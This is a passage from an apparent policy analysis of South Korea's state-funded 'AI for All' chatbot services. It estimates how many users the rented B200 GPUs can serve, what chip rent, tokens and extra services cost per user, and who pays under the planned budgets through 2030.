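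The three operators also cannot share idle chips, so a service that becomes much more popular than expected can use chips from the other two only if the ministry moves them. A single pool of 512 chips would handle uneven demand at launch better than separate blocks of 256, 128 and 128.

### The ministry's estimate

The ministry's figure came with the 2027 budget announcement on 1 September. Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, said the money for AI for All would rent about 2,000 B200s. This would be enough for about 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Gong called the budget sufficient, but the report does not give the assumptions behind the user estimate.

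Ten million users on 2,000 chips are 5,000 per chip. With Nam's throughput and peak factor, this leaves each user

(10,000 × 86,400) ÷ (6 × 5,000) = 28,800 tokens a day.

That is 14 times Nam's 2,000, or 58 answers of 500 tokens, and would make the ministry's estimate extremely generous. But it assumes that all 10,000 tokens per second are output. The next table applies Nam's demand figure of 2,000 written tokens a day and the peak factor of six to each benchmark result.

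| Basis of the estimate | Tokens written per second per chip | Daily users per chip | Daily users on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's reading of the benchmark | 10,000 | 72,000 | 36.9 million |
| Llama 3.3, 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | 5,000 | 36,000 | 18.4 million |
| DeepSeek R1, 1,000 in and 1,000 out | 5,400 | 39,000 | 20.0 million |
| Llama 3.3, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | 680 | 4,900 | 2.5 million |
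| DeepSeek R1, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | 510 | 3,700 | 1.9 million |
| The ministry's ratio | Not given | 5,000 | 2.6 million |

The ministry's ratio is almost the same as the result for Llama with long inputs. This may be a coincidence, as officials could have reached 5,000 in many other ways, such as by allowing for AI agents in 2027 or keeping a large reserve. But input length alone is enough to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Nam's figure fits a plain chatbot that answers short questions from memory, while the ministry's fits one that searches the web before most answers, which is closer to what the operators are building.

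However, the ministry's figure of 5,000 users per chip may be too high. With a model like DeepSeek R1 and long inputs, it would leave each person about 1,500 written tokens a day, enough for three answers. Judging by ChatGPT's figures, active users might ask about seven questions a day, which would take about 3,650 tokens. The 2,000 chips would then serve about 4 million people instead of 10 million, or 8 million with a peak factor of three.

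The ministry's ratio is the better starting point for planning. Gong was defending the budget and had a strong incentive to choose a high number of users, so the ministry probably did not deliberately understate what the chips could do.

### The users the operators expect

At the ministry's ratio, the 512 chips available for the launch can serve about 2.6 million people a day. The operators' targets for the end of 2026 add up to 15 million monthly users. The chips would be enough if about 17% of these users opened the service on a typical day, which works out to about five days a month per user on average.

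This is possible for a new service that many people are only trying out, but it would be low for a chatbot that had become a habit. If a third of the monthly users came back on an average day, the operators would have five million daily users and need about 1,000 chips at the ministry's ratio. With the mixture of search and plain questions described above, they would need about 580, slightly more than the state is lending. Under Nam's assumptions, they would need only about 70.

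The chips are divided unevenly, so two of the three operators can serve fewer people. At the ministry's ratio, the operator with 256 chips could serve 1.3 million people a day, or 26% of its five million monthly users. The other two could each serve 640,000, or 13%. They would have to add their own chips sooner, unless their users came back less often.

Demand in the first days may also be much higher than average. If a tenth of KakaoTalk's 48 million users tried the new service on the same day, it would have 4.8 million users, nearly Kakao's whole target for the year. Suppose each of them asked two questions and received 1,000 tokens in total. With short inputs, 128 chips could deliver about twice the tokens needed, even at a peak factor of six. If every question set off a search, they could deliver only about a quarter of the tokens needed. Kakao could avoid the problem by opening the service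 to its users in stages.

KT's statement that it is preparing its system for 20 million people is harder to interpret. According to iNews24's transcript of the September briefing, KT's Lee Jin-hyung mentioned the figure directly after the target for monthly users, so it probably refers to monthly users. If a third of them used the service on an average day, KT would need about 1,300 B200s at the ministry's ratio, or 93 under Nam's assumptions. KT has at most 256 from the state. Either it expects very light use, it has access to many more chips, or the statement refers to accounts and network capacity rather than running the models.

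SK Telecom's target of 10 million monthly users in 2027 fits the ministry's plans better. If a third of them are active each day, the company needs about 670 chips, or a third of the 2,000. If all three operators reached 10 million monthly users, at that rate they would together have the 10 million daily users that Gong mentioned. But the ministry may not divide the chips equally. Kim Kyung-man said at the same briefing that the GPU budget would probably depend on actual use, so a busy operator may have to wait for more chips until the ministry has compared usage around March.

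The beta test does not show which estimate is closer, because neither the ministry nor the operators appear to have published figures on its load, such as tokens per user or waiting times at busy moments. The operators must already know how many tokens an average answer uses, including search, and publishing that number would remove much of the uncertainty.

### Chips beyond the state's 512

If the operators made their matching investment entirely in chips, one for one, the programme would have 1,024 B200s and could serve about 5.1 million people a day at the ministry's ratio. That would be enough if a third of 15 million monthly users were active each day. But the operators can also spend money on software, staff or marketing, and they do not seem to have disclosed how many chips they will add.

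SK Telecom trained A.X K2 for about 70 days on 512 B200s, as many chips as the state is lending to all three operators together. It is unclear whether it can use those chips for the chatbot. The government's programme for developing Korean foundation models holds its third evaluation in early 2027, as 서 reports, so SK Telecom may need its best chips for training in the same months that people are starting to use the new service.

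Older chips could take over some of the work. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on Nvidia H200s, the generation before the B200. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, an H200 running Llama 3.3 handles 2,978 tokens per second when each user gets 45 per second, about half as many as a B200. For a model like this, a thousand H200s would handle about as many tokens as 500 B200s. For a 4-bit model, they would probably match fewer B200s, because the H200 has no built-in support for 4-bit calculations.

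The service might also use Korean chips. KT's group includes Rebellions, a Korean company that designs inference chips (안, 2026, *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*). Rebellions' membership does not guarantee that the service will run on its chips at launch, and KT has not said how many it might use.

In the only relevant test, SK Telecom ran A.X K2 on Rebellions' ATOM-Max, which achieved 107% of the performance per watt of Nvidia's L40S. This shows that a very large Korean model can run on a Korean chip, but it is little help in estimating capacity. Performance per watt does not measure how many users each chip can serve, and the L40S, with 48 GB of memory, is much weaker than the B200. Rebellions' chips may be more useful at first for smaller models and for tasks such as speech recognition, which would free the B200s for harder questions.

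Smaller models could add more capacity than any of this hardware. Nam noted that SK Telecom also has a model with seven billion parameters, which needs about a fifth as much computation per token as A.X K2. If the small model generated 70% of the text, the average computation per token would fall by more than half, and the same chips could serve roughly twice as many people. But answers would be weaker whenever the software sent a difficult question to the small model.

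## What one user costs

The ministry's September figures also give a cost per user. Kim Kyung-man said that about 170 billion won of the 2027 budget would pay for GPUs, and that the government had worked out this sum from the rent for about 2,000 B200s, according to iNews24's transcript of the briefing. Together with the estimate of 10 million daily users, this gives:

170 billion won ÷ 2,000 chips = 85 million won per chip per year

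85 million won ÷ 8,760 hours = about 9,700 won per chip-hour

170 billion won ÷ 10 million daily users = 17,000 won per daily user per year, or about 47 won a day

A chip-hour costs about $7.20 and a daily user about $12.70 a year, at the 2 November exchange rate of 1,343.8 won per dollar (정, 2026, *원·달러 환율 9.5원 오른 1343.8원*).

These results assume that the state rents every chip around the clock all year, that the 170 billion won pays only for rent, and that 10 million people use the services every day. The last assumption matters most, because an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. With 5 million daily users, each would cost 34,000 won. For the same reason, an extra question at four in the morning costs almost nothing, while extra questions at the evening peak require the state to rent more chips.

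The cost per monthly user is lower. It is about 5,700 won a year, or 470 won a month, if a third of monthly users open the service on an average day.

### The cost per token

Nam assumed that a B200 generates 10,000 tokens per second, or 36 million an hour. If the chip were always busy, at 9,700 won an hour, a million tokens would cost 9,700 ÷ 36, or about 270 won. With a peak factor of six, the chips run at a sixth of their capacity on average, which raises the cost to about 1,600 won ($1.20). Nam's average user, who receives 2,000 tokens a day, would then cost 3.2 won a day, about a fourteenth of the ministry's 47 won.

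If the real throughput is a third as high, the cost triples to about 4,900 won per million tokens, or 9.7 won per user per day. This is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running Kimi, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at $0.13 per million tokens on a B200 that costs $1.73 an hour. That works out to about 3,700 tokens per second, most of which the model reads rather than generates.

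The table applies the state's rent and a peak factor of six to the throughput figures from the capacity estimates. The price of the output includes the cost of reading the input.

| Basis | Tokens written per second per chip | Won per million tokens written | Won per user per day | Won per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's reading of the benchmark | 10,000 | 1,600 | 3.2 | 1,200 |
| A third of Nam's throughput | 3,333 | 4,900 | 9.7 | 3,500 |
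| Llama 3.3, short inputs | 5,000 | 3,200 | 6.5 | 2,400 |
| Llama 3.3, long inputs | 680 | 23,800 | 48 | 17,400 |
| DeepSeek R1, long inputs | 510 | 31,700 | 63 | 23,100 |

All costs per user assume 2,000 written tokens a day. The long-input rows rise to about 83 and 111 won a day if a user asks seven questions a day instead of four. Every cost in the table halves if the peak factor is three instead of six. Even the most expensive combination comes to about 40,500 won a year, so a person who uses the chatbot normally is cheap to serve. The budget problem arises because there are millions of users and a few of them use far more.

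### Whether 9,700 won an hour is a realistic rent

GPU rents changed so much in 2026 that the cost of serving one user depends on the month. A B200 rented for $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to data from Ornn, which tracks rental prices, cited by the investor Tunguz (2026). TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported that the price reached $6.11 on 30 May, a record at the time. In late November it was $9.07, 48% higher than in late August, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe.

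The late-August price must therefore have been about $6.10. The ministry announced its budget on 1 September. Its 9,700 won was worth about $7.10 at the next day's exchange rate of 1,368.7 won to the dollar (김, 2026, *원·달러 환율, 다시 1360원대로···전날 상승분 반납*), about 16% more than the market price. By late November, the ministry's figure was about 20% below it.

List prices are closer to the ministry's figure. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $7.99 for a B200 in early November, 11% above the ministry's figure. On-demand customers can leave at any time, so a customer who commits to 2,000 chips for a year should get a discount. For the older H100, the median reserved price was 17% below the median on-demand price, although the two medians cover different sets of providers. A similar discount on the B200 would bring it to about $6.65, below the ministry's figure.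 The Korean cloud company Elice listed the B200 at $6.82 in July, before the autumn price increase.

If the state had to pay $9.07, its 170 billion won would rent about 1,590 chips instead of 2,000. At the ministry's ratio, those chips could serve 8 million people a day, and the cost per daily user would rise to about 21,400 won a year.

Prices may already be falling for customers of this size. SpaceX, which rents out many Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of the B200's generation from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk said in late November that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). But the B200's rental price rose 4.7% that week to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The ministry's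 estimate was reasonable in September, but at December prices it leaves little margin unless the state gets a good long-term contract.

### Renting or buying

The state has also bought GPUs. In 2025 it committed about 1.46 trillion won to 13,000 of them, or roughly 112 million won each. That average is hard to compare with the rent because it mixes two kinds of chip and includes some chips the state does not use.

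The exact total was 13,136 chips, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Of these, 10,080 were B200s and 3,056 were older H200s. Three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, run the chips and keep 2,680 of them for their own use. Dividing the budget by the 10,456 chips left for the state gives about 140 million won per chip.

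NHN Cloud's part gives a better estimate of the B200's price because it includes no H200s. Digital Today reported that the company was responsible for more than 1 trillion won of the budget and installed 7,656 B200s. That is at least 131 million won per chip, or 163 million if the budget is divided only among the 6,120 chips the state owns.

The price must have covered much more than servers. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, estimates that a server with eight B200s costs $450,000 to $550,000, or about 76 to 92 million won per chip. That leaves at least 39 million won per chip of NHN Cloud's price for everything else. Its installation includes water cooling and a network that joins about 4,000 GPUs into one cluster. The price may also cover running costs, and the chips that the cloud companies keep may be part of their payment for housing the rest.

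At 85 million won a year, the rent for a B200 reaches NHN Cloud's price of 131 million won in about 18 months, and the higher figure of 163 million in about 23. Electricity has little effect on this comparison. A B200 draws about one kilowatt. If the rest of the server and the cooling double that, and electricity costs 200 won per kilowatt-hour, powering one chip costs 3.5 million won a year, or 4% of the rent.

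Renting one chip at a constant price from 2027 to 2030 would cost 340 million won. Buying it at the higher price and paying for its power would cost about 177 million won, plus staff and repairs. Large cloud companies can own chips for even less. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 costs them $1.73 an hour, about a quarter of the state's rent. The rest of the rent covers the owner's profit and the risk that the chip stands idle, and in 2026 it also reflected a shortage of chips.

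Renting still lets the state cut back if few people use the service, or switch to newer chips. The 2027 budget already includes 3.85 trillion won, separately, for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, or 385 million won each, as 서 reported. In June the government had planned to spend about 2 trillion won on 10,000 of the latest chips, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. When so many faster chips arrive, a B200 could lose much of its value.

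In 2026, however, older chips kept their value well. The H200 still rented for $6.53 an hour in late November. If the government expects to support the services until 2030, buying at least the chips the services need every day would probably be cheaper, but renting better fits the plan for the state to withdraw once the market can sustain itself.

### What companies charge for tokens

A third check is the price companies charge for the use of their models, usually set per million tokens. A Korean developer's price has to cover the same hardware. With long inputs, a B200 running a model like DeepSeek R1 handles 4,610 tokens per second, input and output combined. At the state's rent, that is about 585 won per million tokens if the chip is always busy, and about 3,500 won with a peak factor of six. A Korean company that sells a similar model for less than 585 won must have cheaper chips or more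 efficient software, or be willing to lose money.

Under the quota, at least 30% of a service's use must go to other Korean companies' models, so these prices directly affect its costs. Suppose an average user needs 18,000 tokens a day, 16,000 read and 2,000 written, and the operator buys 30% of them at 1,000 won per million. Those purchased tokens cost 5.4 won a day, or about 2,000 won a year. At 3,500 won per million, they cost about 6,900 won a year. Operators may get better terms from developers in their own corporate groups.

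Recent figures on what customers actually pay come from the United States. Companies that use the spending platform Ramp paid an average of $0.45 per million tokens in mid-November, or about 605 won, according to SpaceX资讯. Anthropic's average price was $0.75, or about 1,000 won. These averages understate the price of new text because they include a lot of text that the models had already processed, for which developers usually charge less.

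Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the state's money would go to idle chips. The state's cost per token is close to the American average if the chips are always busy, but about six times as high at the assumed peak factor. A company that sells worldwide can fill the quiet hours in one country with customers in another. AI for All serves one country in one time zone, so its chips will be mostly idle at night unless the operators use them for other work, such as training or processing documents that nobody needs before morning.

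### Why ChatGPT costs ten times as much

In January 2026, ChatGPT's Go plan cost 15,000 won a month in Korea and its Plus plan cost 29,000 won, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Era of "Value for Money" with ChatGPT and Gemini*. Google's cheaper plan, AI Plus, cost 11,000 won. Renting chips for a daily user of AI for All costs about 1,400 won a month, roughly a tenth of the Go price and a twentieth of the Plus price.

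Much of this gap exists because subscriptions also have to cover the cost of free users. Only 4–5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in July 2025, so each paying user has to cover about 20 others. If 5% of users pay 29,000 won a month, the income is 1,450 won per user, almost exactly what AI for All would spend on chips for each daily user. The match is partly a coincidence, since many ChatGPT users do not use it every day and many subscribers pay less than 29,000 won. But the calculation shows that a subscription price can be high even when the cost per person is low.

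Subscribers also use more. At 23,800 won per million written tokens, 29,000 won pays for about 1.2 million tokens a month, or 41,000 a day, which is 20 times what Nam's average user needs. A programmer or a student who uploads long documents could easily exceed that. The price also has to cover research, training, staff and sales, and it buys access to stronger models that may cost more to run.

So the Korean government can offer a basic chatbot cheaply because most people need few tokens, but it cannot save people 29,000 won a month by spending 1,400 won.

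Advertising would cover only part of the cost. OpenAI expected about $2 (2,700 won) a year in advertising revenue from each free user, which is 16% of the chip rent for a daily user. If each monthly user brought in this much and a third of them used the service on an average day, advertising would cover nearly half of the rent.

### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

The cost of producing a token with a given model keeps falling, which will lower the cost per user, but many tasks need more tokens than before, which will raise it.

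Software is a clear example of the first trend. In 2025 Nvidia raised the maximum output of gpt-oss-120b on a B200 fivefold in two months. If the rent stays the same, this cuts the cost per token by 80%, and the quality of the answers doesn't change because the model is the same. Nvidia's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?* puts the cost of this fairly small model at as little as two cents (27 won) per million tokens, which is the chip maker's best case.

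Newer hardware also lowers the cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the B200 with the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs very closely. At 58 tokens per second per user, GLM 5, another large Chinese model, costs $0.19 per million tokens on the B200 and $0.05 on the rack. The ministry counts its capacity in B200s, but an operator could serve more people for the same money if it could rent these racks at a similar price per chip.

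Market prices have also fallen quickly. Anthropic's average price per million tokens fell from $1.46 in late August 2026 to $0.75 in late November. Some of this drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models or reusing more text, so the fall at fixed quality could be larger or smaller by an unknown amount.

But lower token prices do not automatically benefit operators that rent chips. Ornn's B200 rental price almost quadrupled between early March and late November. If software became five times as efficient while rents rose that much, the cost per token would fall by only about 20%.

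The second trend was already strong in 2025, when the new version of DeepSeek R1 used almost twice as many tokens per mathematics problem as the previous one. The average input on OpenRouter had also grown about fourfold. Reasoning also raises the cost of each token, because users want the hidden text to be generated quickly. On a B200, Kimi costs $0.13 per million tokens when each user receives 63 tokens per second, but $0.80 at 143 tokens per second.

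In 2026, companies' total use kept growing, but not always fast enough to offset lower prices. Ramp's customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, then only 1.5% in August and September combined. In the month to 15 November, their use rose 27% while the average price fell 11%, so spending grew about 12%. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said the earlier slowdown happened because much office work does not need a smarter model, so once a model is good enough, lower prices add little demand.

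This is encouraging for AI for All, where most questions are simple. The cost may stay stable as long as the service is mainly a chatbot, but agents could raise it if they use many more tokens. Suppose the cost per token halves, and the average user replaces one of four daily questions with an agent task that needs four times as many tokens as a question. The annual chip rent per daily user falls from 17,000 won to about 15,000. If the task instead goes to a group of agents that needs 15 times as many tokens as a question, the rent rises to about 38,000 won, even at half the cost per token.

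### Costs besides the chips

The 17,000 won excludes several things a national service needs. Web search could be the largest of these costs for some operators. At about 23 won per search, or $17 per thousand, two searches a day would double the cost of a daily user. KT's group includes Daum's search service, so KT may pay much less for each extra search, but an operator that buys results from another company has to pay for every search.

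Callers to SK Telecom's phone service are likely to cost more than people who type the same questions. SK Telecom owns its network, which should keep the cost of the line low, but speech recognition has to run for as long as the caller is talking, including the pauses. If speech and the line together cost 16 won per minute, three minutes of talking a day would cost as much as the whole chip rent.

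Safety filtering is probably cheaper. Operators can use a small model to check questions and answers for dangerous content. If that model has a tenth of the main model's active parameters and reads all of the text once, it adds roughly 10% to the computation. People still have to review difficult cases and complaints.

The 2027 budget is a rough guide to staff and similar costs. It gives each operator 10 billion won for running its system, keeping it stable and working with partner companies. Spread over 10 million daily users, the three grants come to 3,000 won per user per year. If an operator has 3.3 million daily users, 1% of them contact support each month and each contact costs 5,000 won, support alone would cost about 2 billion won a year, a fifth of the operator's grant.

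Once a model has millions of users, answering their questions costs far more than the final training run. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 B200s for about 70 days, which would cost about 8.3 billion won at the state's rental rate, or 830 won for each of 10 million daily users. The real cost is higher because it also includes data, researchers and failed experiments, and SK Telecom will have to train new models to keep up.

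## What the state and the operators may have to pay up to 2030

AI for All would be a small item in the state budget even if it became very popular, because renting chips costs 17,000 won a year for each daily user. It is less clear who pays when use exceeds the plan, because the ministry intends to contribute a fixed sum each year while the operators have to offer a service without usage limits.

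### The public money year by year

An official told Money Today that the ministry had no budget for the programme in 2026, so it lent the operators chips instead. At 85 million won per chip per year, the rate on which the 2027 budget is based, renting 512 B200s would cost about 44 billion won a year, or 15 billion won for the last four months of 2026.

When the tender opened, support for later years was still undecided. 장 (2026) reported in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은* that the ministry would settle the amount and form of this support with other ministries and parliament. On 1 September the government proposed 250 billion won for 2027. Han and Shin (2026) report in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* that about 170 billion of this is for chip rent and 30 billion goes directly to the operators, 10 billion each. The remaining 50 billion is a shared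 fund for connecting other companies' agents to the three platforms.

The direct support is small. Each lead company has to agree with its partners on how to divide the 10 billion won. SK Telecom's group has 20 companies, so an equal split would give each 500 million won, enough to pay a handful of engineers. The 50 billion won for agents may not all go to outside developers. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said in September that the government could also give this money directly to the operators' platforms, according to iNews24's transcript.

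Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, bringing total spending to 825 trillion (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The ministry's AI budget stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, according to a report the next day (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

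Neither the ministry nor parliament seems to have published the final amount for AI for All. It is probably still 250 billion won, but the unchanged total of 9.4 trillion won is weak evidence for this. The September proposal totalled 9.4211 trillion won, so parliament could have cut 70 billion won from AI for All, more than a quarter of its budget, and the total would still round to 9.4 trillion.

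| Year | Planned state support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 512 B200s on loan, no money | In place |
| 2027 | 250 billion won: 170 for chips, 30 for operators, 50 for agents | Budget passed, final amount for the programme not published |
| 2028, 2029, 2030 | 250 billion won a year | Ministry plan, not yet voted on, no published breakdown |
| From 2031 | None announced | |

The figures for 2028 to 2030 come from the ministry's project proposal. Together with the 2027 figure, they add up to 1 trillion won. But parliament votes on the budget one year at a time, and there is no published estimate of how many chips or users the money should cover in those years.

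Officials have also given different end dates. In May, Bae told the cabinet that the service would be free through 2028 and that private companies would then take the lead, according to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. By August the plan was for five years of support, according to *통신3사에 카카오·이스트소프트까지···'모두의 AI' 출사표* (박, 2026). In July Kim and Han had described a gradual phase-out once the platforms had users and their own revenue. A flat budget of 250 billion won a year through 2030 includes no phase-out, so either later budgets will be smaller than planned or support will end abruptly.

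### What more users would cost

The table multiplies the ministry's cost per daily user by three possible numbers of users. Ten million is the ministry's estimate for 2027, and 23 million is the number of Koreans who already use generative AI. The last row uses the population of 51 million given in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026). The last two columns show the cost if each user needed five times as many tokens.

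| Daily users | B200s needed | Chip rent per year, billion won | Share of the 2027 state budget | Rent at five times the tokens, billion won | Share of the 2027 state budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,000 | 170 | 0.02% | 850 | 0.10% |
| 23 million | 4,600 | 391 | 0.05% | 1,955 | 0.24% |
| 51 million | 10,200 | 867 | 0.11% | 4,335 | 0.53% |

The lower rows are extreme because they count daily users, not monthly users. If a third of monthly users are active on an average day, 10 million daily users means 30 million monthly users, more than the number of Koreans who now use any generative AI. If every resident used the services at least once a month, the same ratio would give 17 million daily users, and the chips would cost 289 billion won a year. The planned 170 billion won would therefore cover a very successful launch of a plain chatbot, if the ministry's estimate of 5,000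 daily users per chip is right.

Token use could plausibly rise fivefold once agents arrive, because it would rise four and a half times if a group of agents handled just one of four daily questions. With a fivefold rise, serving even the ministry's 10 million daily users would cost more than three times the entire AI for All budget.

The state could still pay even in the most expensive case. The 4.3 trillion won required is only slightly more than the net amount that parliament added in the final version of the 2027 budget. But it is 46% of the ministry's AI budget, so the ministry would need large cuts elsewhere or a much larger allocation. That case would also require 51,000 B200s, about four times as many GPUs as the state's entire 2025 purchase programme provided. B200 rents almost quadrupled between early March and late November 2026, and an order of that size could push them up further.

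The government would also have less to spend if demand for chips weakened before 2030. Total spending in the 2027 budget is 13.3% higher than in the original 2026 budget, and 박's budget report attributes the record growth to tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. Weaker chip demand would probably also lower GPU rents, which would partly offset the effect on this programme.

### Falling prices and rising use

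The cost of a token will change over the four years, as will the number of users and how much they use. The next table assumes that average daily users rise from 6 million in 2027 to 10 million in 2028, 14 million in 2029 and 17 million in 2030, when every resident would be a monthly user. It also assumes that tokens per user grow to 1.7 times the 2027 level in 2028, 2.9 times in 2029 and five times in 2030. The columns differ only in how fast the cost per token falls.

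| Year | Daily users | Cost per token unchanged | Falls 30% a year | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 million | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 2028 | 10 million | 289 | 202 | 145 |
| 2029 | 14 million | 690 | 338 | 173 |
| 2030 | 17 million | 1,445 | 496 | 181 |
| Total | | 2,526 | 1,138 | 600 |

All amounts are chip rent in billions of won. For 2029 with a 30% annual fall, for example, the calculation is

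14 million × 17,000 won × 2.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 338 billion won.

If the state keeps spending 170 billion won a year on chips, it will spend 680 billion won over the four years. That is more than the total in the last column, about 60% of the total in the middle column, and just over a quarter of the total with unchanged costs. On this path, the cost per token has to fall by about half every year for a flat budget to be enough.

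It is unclear from the 2026 evidence which column is most realistic. Better software can halve the cost within months, but B200 rents rose enough in 2026 to more than cancel such a saving. The first-year figure is also uncertain, although the 2027 funding would still cover 8 million daily users at late-November rents, more than the 6 million in the table.

Cheaper Korean chips could reduce the bill. Baek Jun-ho, the chief executive of FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of inference chips, told the September briefing that the company would try to have domestic chips produce 70–80% of the programme's tokens "at an economical cost". If they produced 75% of the tokens at half the current cost, the total would fall by 37.5%, slightly more than one year's progress in the middle column. But Baek gave no price or date, and the operators would first have to show that their largest models run well on these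 chips.

All these totals exclude the other 80 billion won in the annual budget and the operators' own costs, such as web search, telephone calls and staff.

### Who pays when the money runs out

People's use of the services could cost more than the state's fixed budget covers. If 23 million people used them every day and each needed as much computing as the ministry assumed, the chips would cost 391 billion won. The state would pay 170 billion, and the operators would have to pay the other 221 billion, or about 74 billion each. That is seven times the direct support each operator receives.

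If they refused, the same 170 billion won would have to cover all 23 million daily users. That is about 7,400 won per user per year instead of 17,000, enough for 43% of the computing. The operators could lower the quality of answers at busy times without announcing a limit, and the services would still be free and unlimited on paper.

Officials have not promised to pay the whole cost. Han wrote in September that the government planned to "cover" nationwide operating costs from 2027. The ministry was more cautious on 28 August, when it promised to support the cost of serving the whole population, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시*. The difference between covering and supporting the cost could be hundreds of billions of won if the services become popular.

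The government could also ask parliament for more money during the year. This would not be unusual, since the ministry's 2026 spending relied on a supplementary budget, as 서 reported. There would also be political pressure to do so. Bae said in September that some in government talked about tolerating failure, but that they were determined to make AI for All succeed. The operators know that it would be awkward for the government to let the services slow down a few months after such a promise.

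Kim Won-bae expects the government to get the blame in either case. If companies limit use because costs rise, people will complain to the government that promised unlimited access. If the government demands more functions to satisfy them, it interferes with the companies' prices and service design. The column appeared in June, before the tender, but the rules published since then still don't draw a clear line between essential and advanced functions, so each new function could start a dispute about who should pay for it.

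Operators will certainly bear the cost of using foreign models. They may use them for a limited share of requests, but the state's support does not cover that use, as 장 reported. Suppose an average user needs 18,000 tokens a day, including input, and a foreign model handles 20% of them at 1,000 won per million tokens. This costs 3.6 won per user a day, or about 1,300 won a year. For an operator with 3.3 million daily users, the yearly total is 4.4 billion won, almost half of the direct support for its whole group. The actual cost may be higher because operators would send foreign models the hardest questions, which take the most tokens.

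### Matching investment and chip support based on use

Nam reported that the tender also required the companies to match the state's chips with their own investment. Neither the ratio nor the amounts the three groups promised seem to be public. If they had to match the chips' value one for one for the last four months of 2026, the operator with 256 chips would have to invest about 7 billion won and the other two about 3.6 billion each, which are modest sums for large telecoms and internet companies. Matching the 2027 chip rent one for one would cost them 170 billion won together, but it is unclear whether the requirement continues once money replaces the loaned chips.

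From about March 2027, the division of the chip money will probably depend on actual use. Kim Kyung-man said operators with more subscribers and more active users could receive a larger share. Officials have not published a formula, and do not seem to have explained how they will divide the money from January until the review.

Under a simple version of the rule, the 170 billion won would be divided in proportion to daily users. If each operator had 3.33 million daily users, each would receive about 57 billion won, or 17,000 won per user, exactly covering the cost of the chips.

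If one operator then doubles its users while the others keep the same number, the same total support is divided among 13.3 million users and falls to 12,750 won each. The growing operator now receives 85 billion won, but its chips cost 113 billion. Its support has risen by 28 billion won and its costs by 57 billion. The other two each lose 14 billion won in support, although their users and costs have not changed.

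Under such a rule, every operator would pay for part of its own growth and part of its rivals' growth. Not growing would also be risky, because an operator that loses share loses money for users it still has to serve. All three could end up recruiting people they cannot afford to serve well. A fixed payment per active user would avoid this, but the state would carry the risk of high demand and could no longer cap its spending. The ministry could combine the two by paying per user up to a maximum.

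How the ministry measures use will also affect the operators' incentives. Counting tokens would give them little reason to make their software more efficient, while counting people would reward brief visits, which Kakao and KT can easily generate through a button in an app or on a television. Kim Kyung-man mentioned both subscribers and activity, so the ministry may be trying to balance the two. Bae told the operators that the programme was meant to encourage cooperation rather than competition, which is hard to reconcile with dividing a fixed sum according to use.

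KT's plan not to recruit users too aggressively is consistent with these incentives. An operator that expected to earn money from every extra user would probably recruit more aggressively, although KT may have wanted a safe launch.

### Whether the operators can earn the money

Kim Won-bae's main financial argument is that free AI differs from earlier free internet services. Search engines and social networks covered their costs by using people's data to sell targeted advertising. Chatbot conversations may help a company improve its model, but they don't automatically bring in enough money to pay for the computation. Agents increase that cost because they repeat many steps for each task.

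The ministry plans to let the operators look for income outside the free basic functions. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea in August that the first stage had to be free and that each operator would then have to find a business model. Kim compared the situation to the early internet, when search advertising solved the revenue problem. That precedent shows that a solution can arrive late, but not that one will arrive before the subsidies end. ZDNet Korea also noted that no company in Korea or abroad yet had a proven revenue model for AI services.

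An operator with 10 million monthly users, SK Telecom's target for 2027, would have chip costs of about 57 billion won a year if a third of those users were active each day. The table gives a rough estimate of what such an operator could earn. Its assumptions are meant to be modest, but they are not based on Korean data.

| Source | Assumption | Income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2,700 won per monthly user, OpenAI's expectation for its free users | 27 billion won |
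| Paid tier | 1% of monthly users pay 10,000 won a month | 12 billion won |
| Commissions | Two extra bookings per user, each worth 30,000 won, at 3% | 18 billion won |
| Customer retention | 20,000 mobile customers stay a year longer, each paying 50,000 won a month | 12 billion won |

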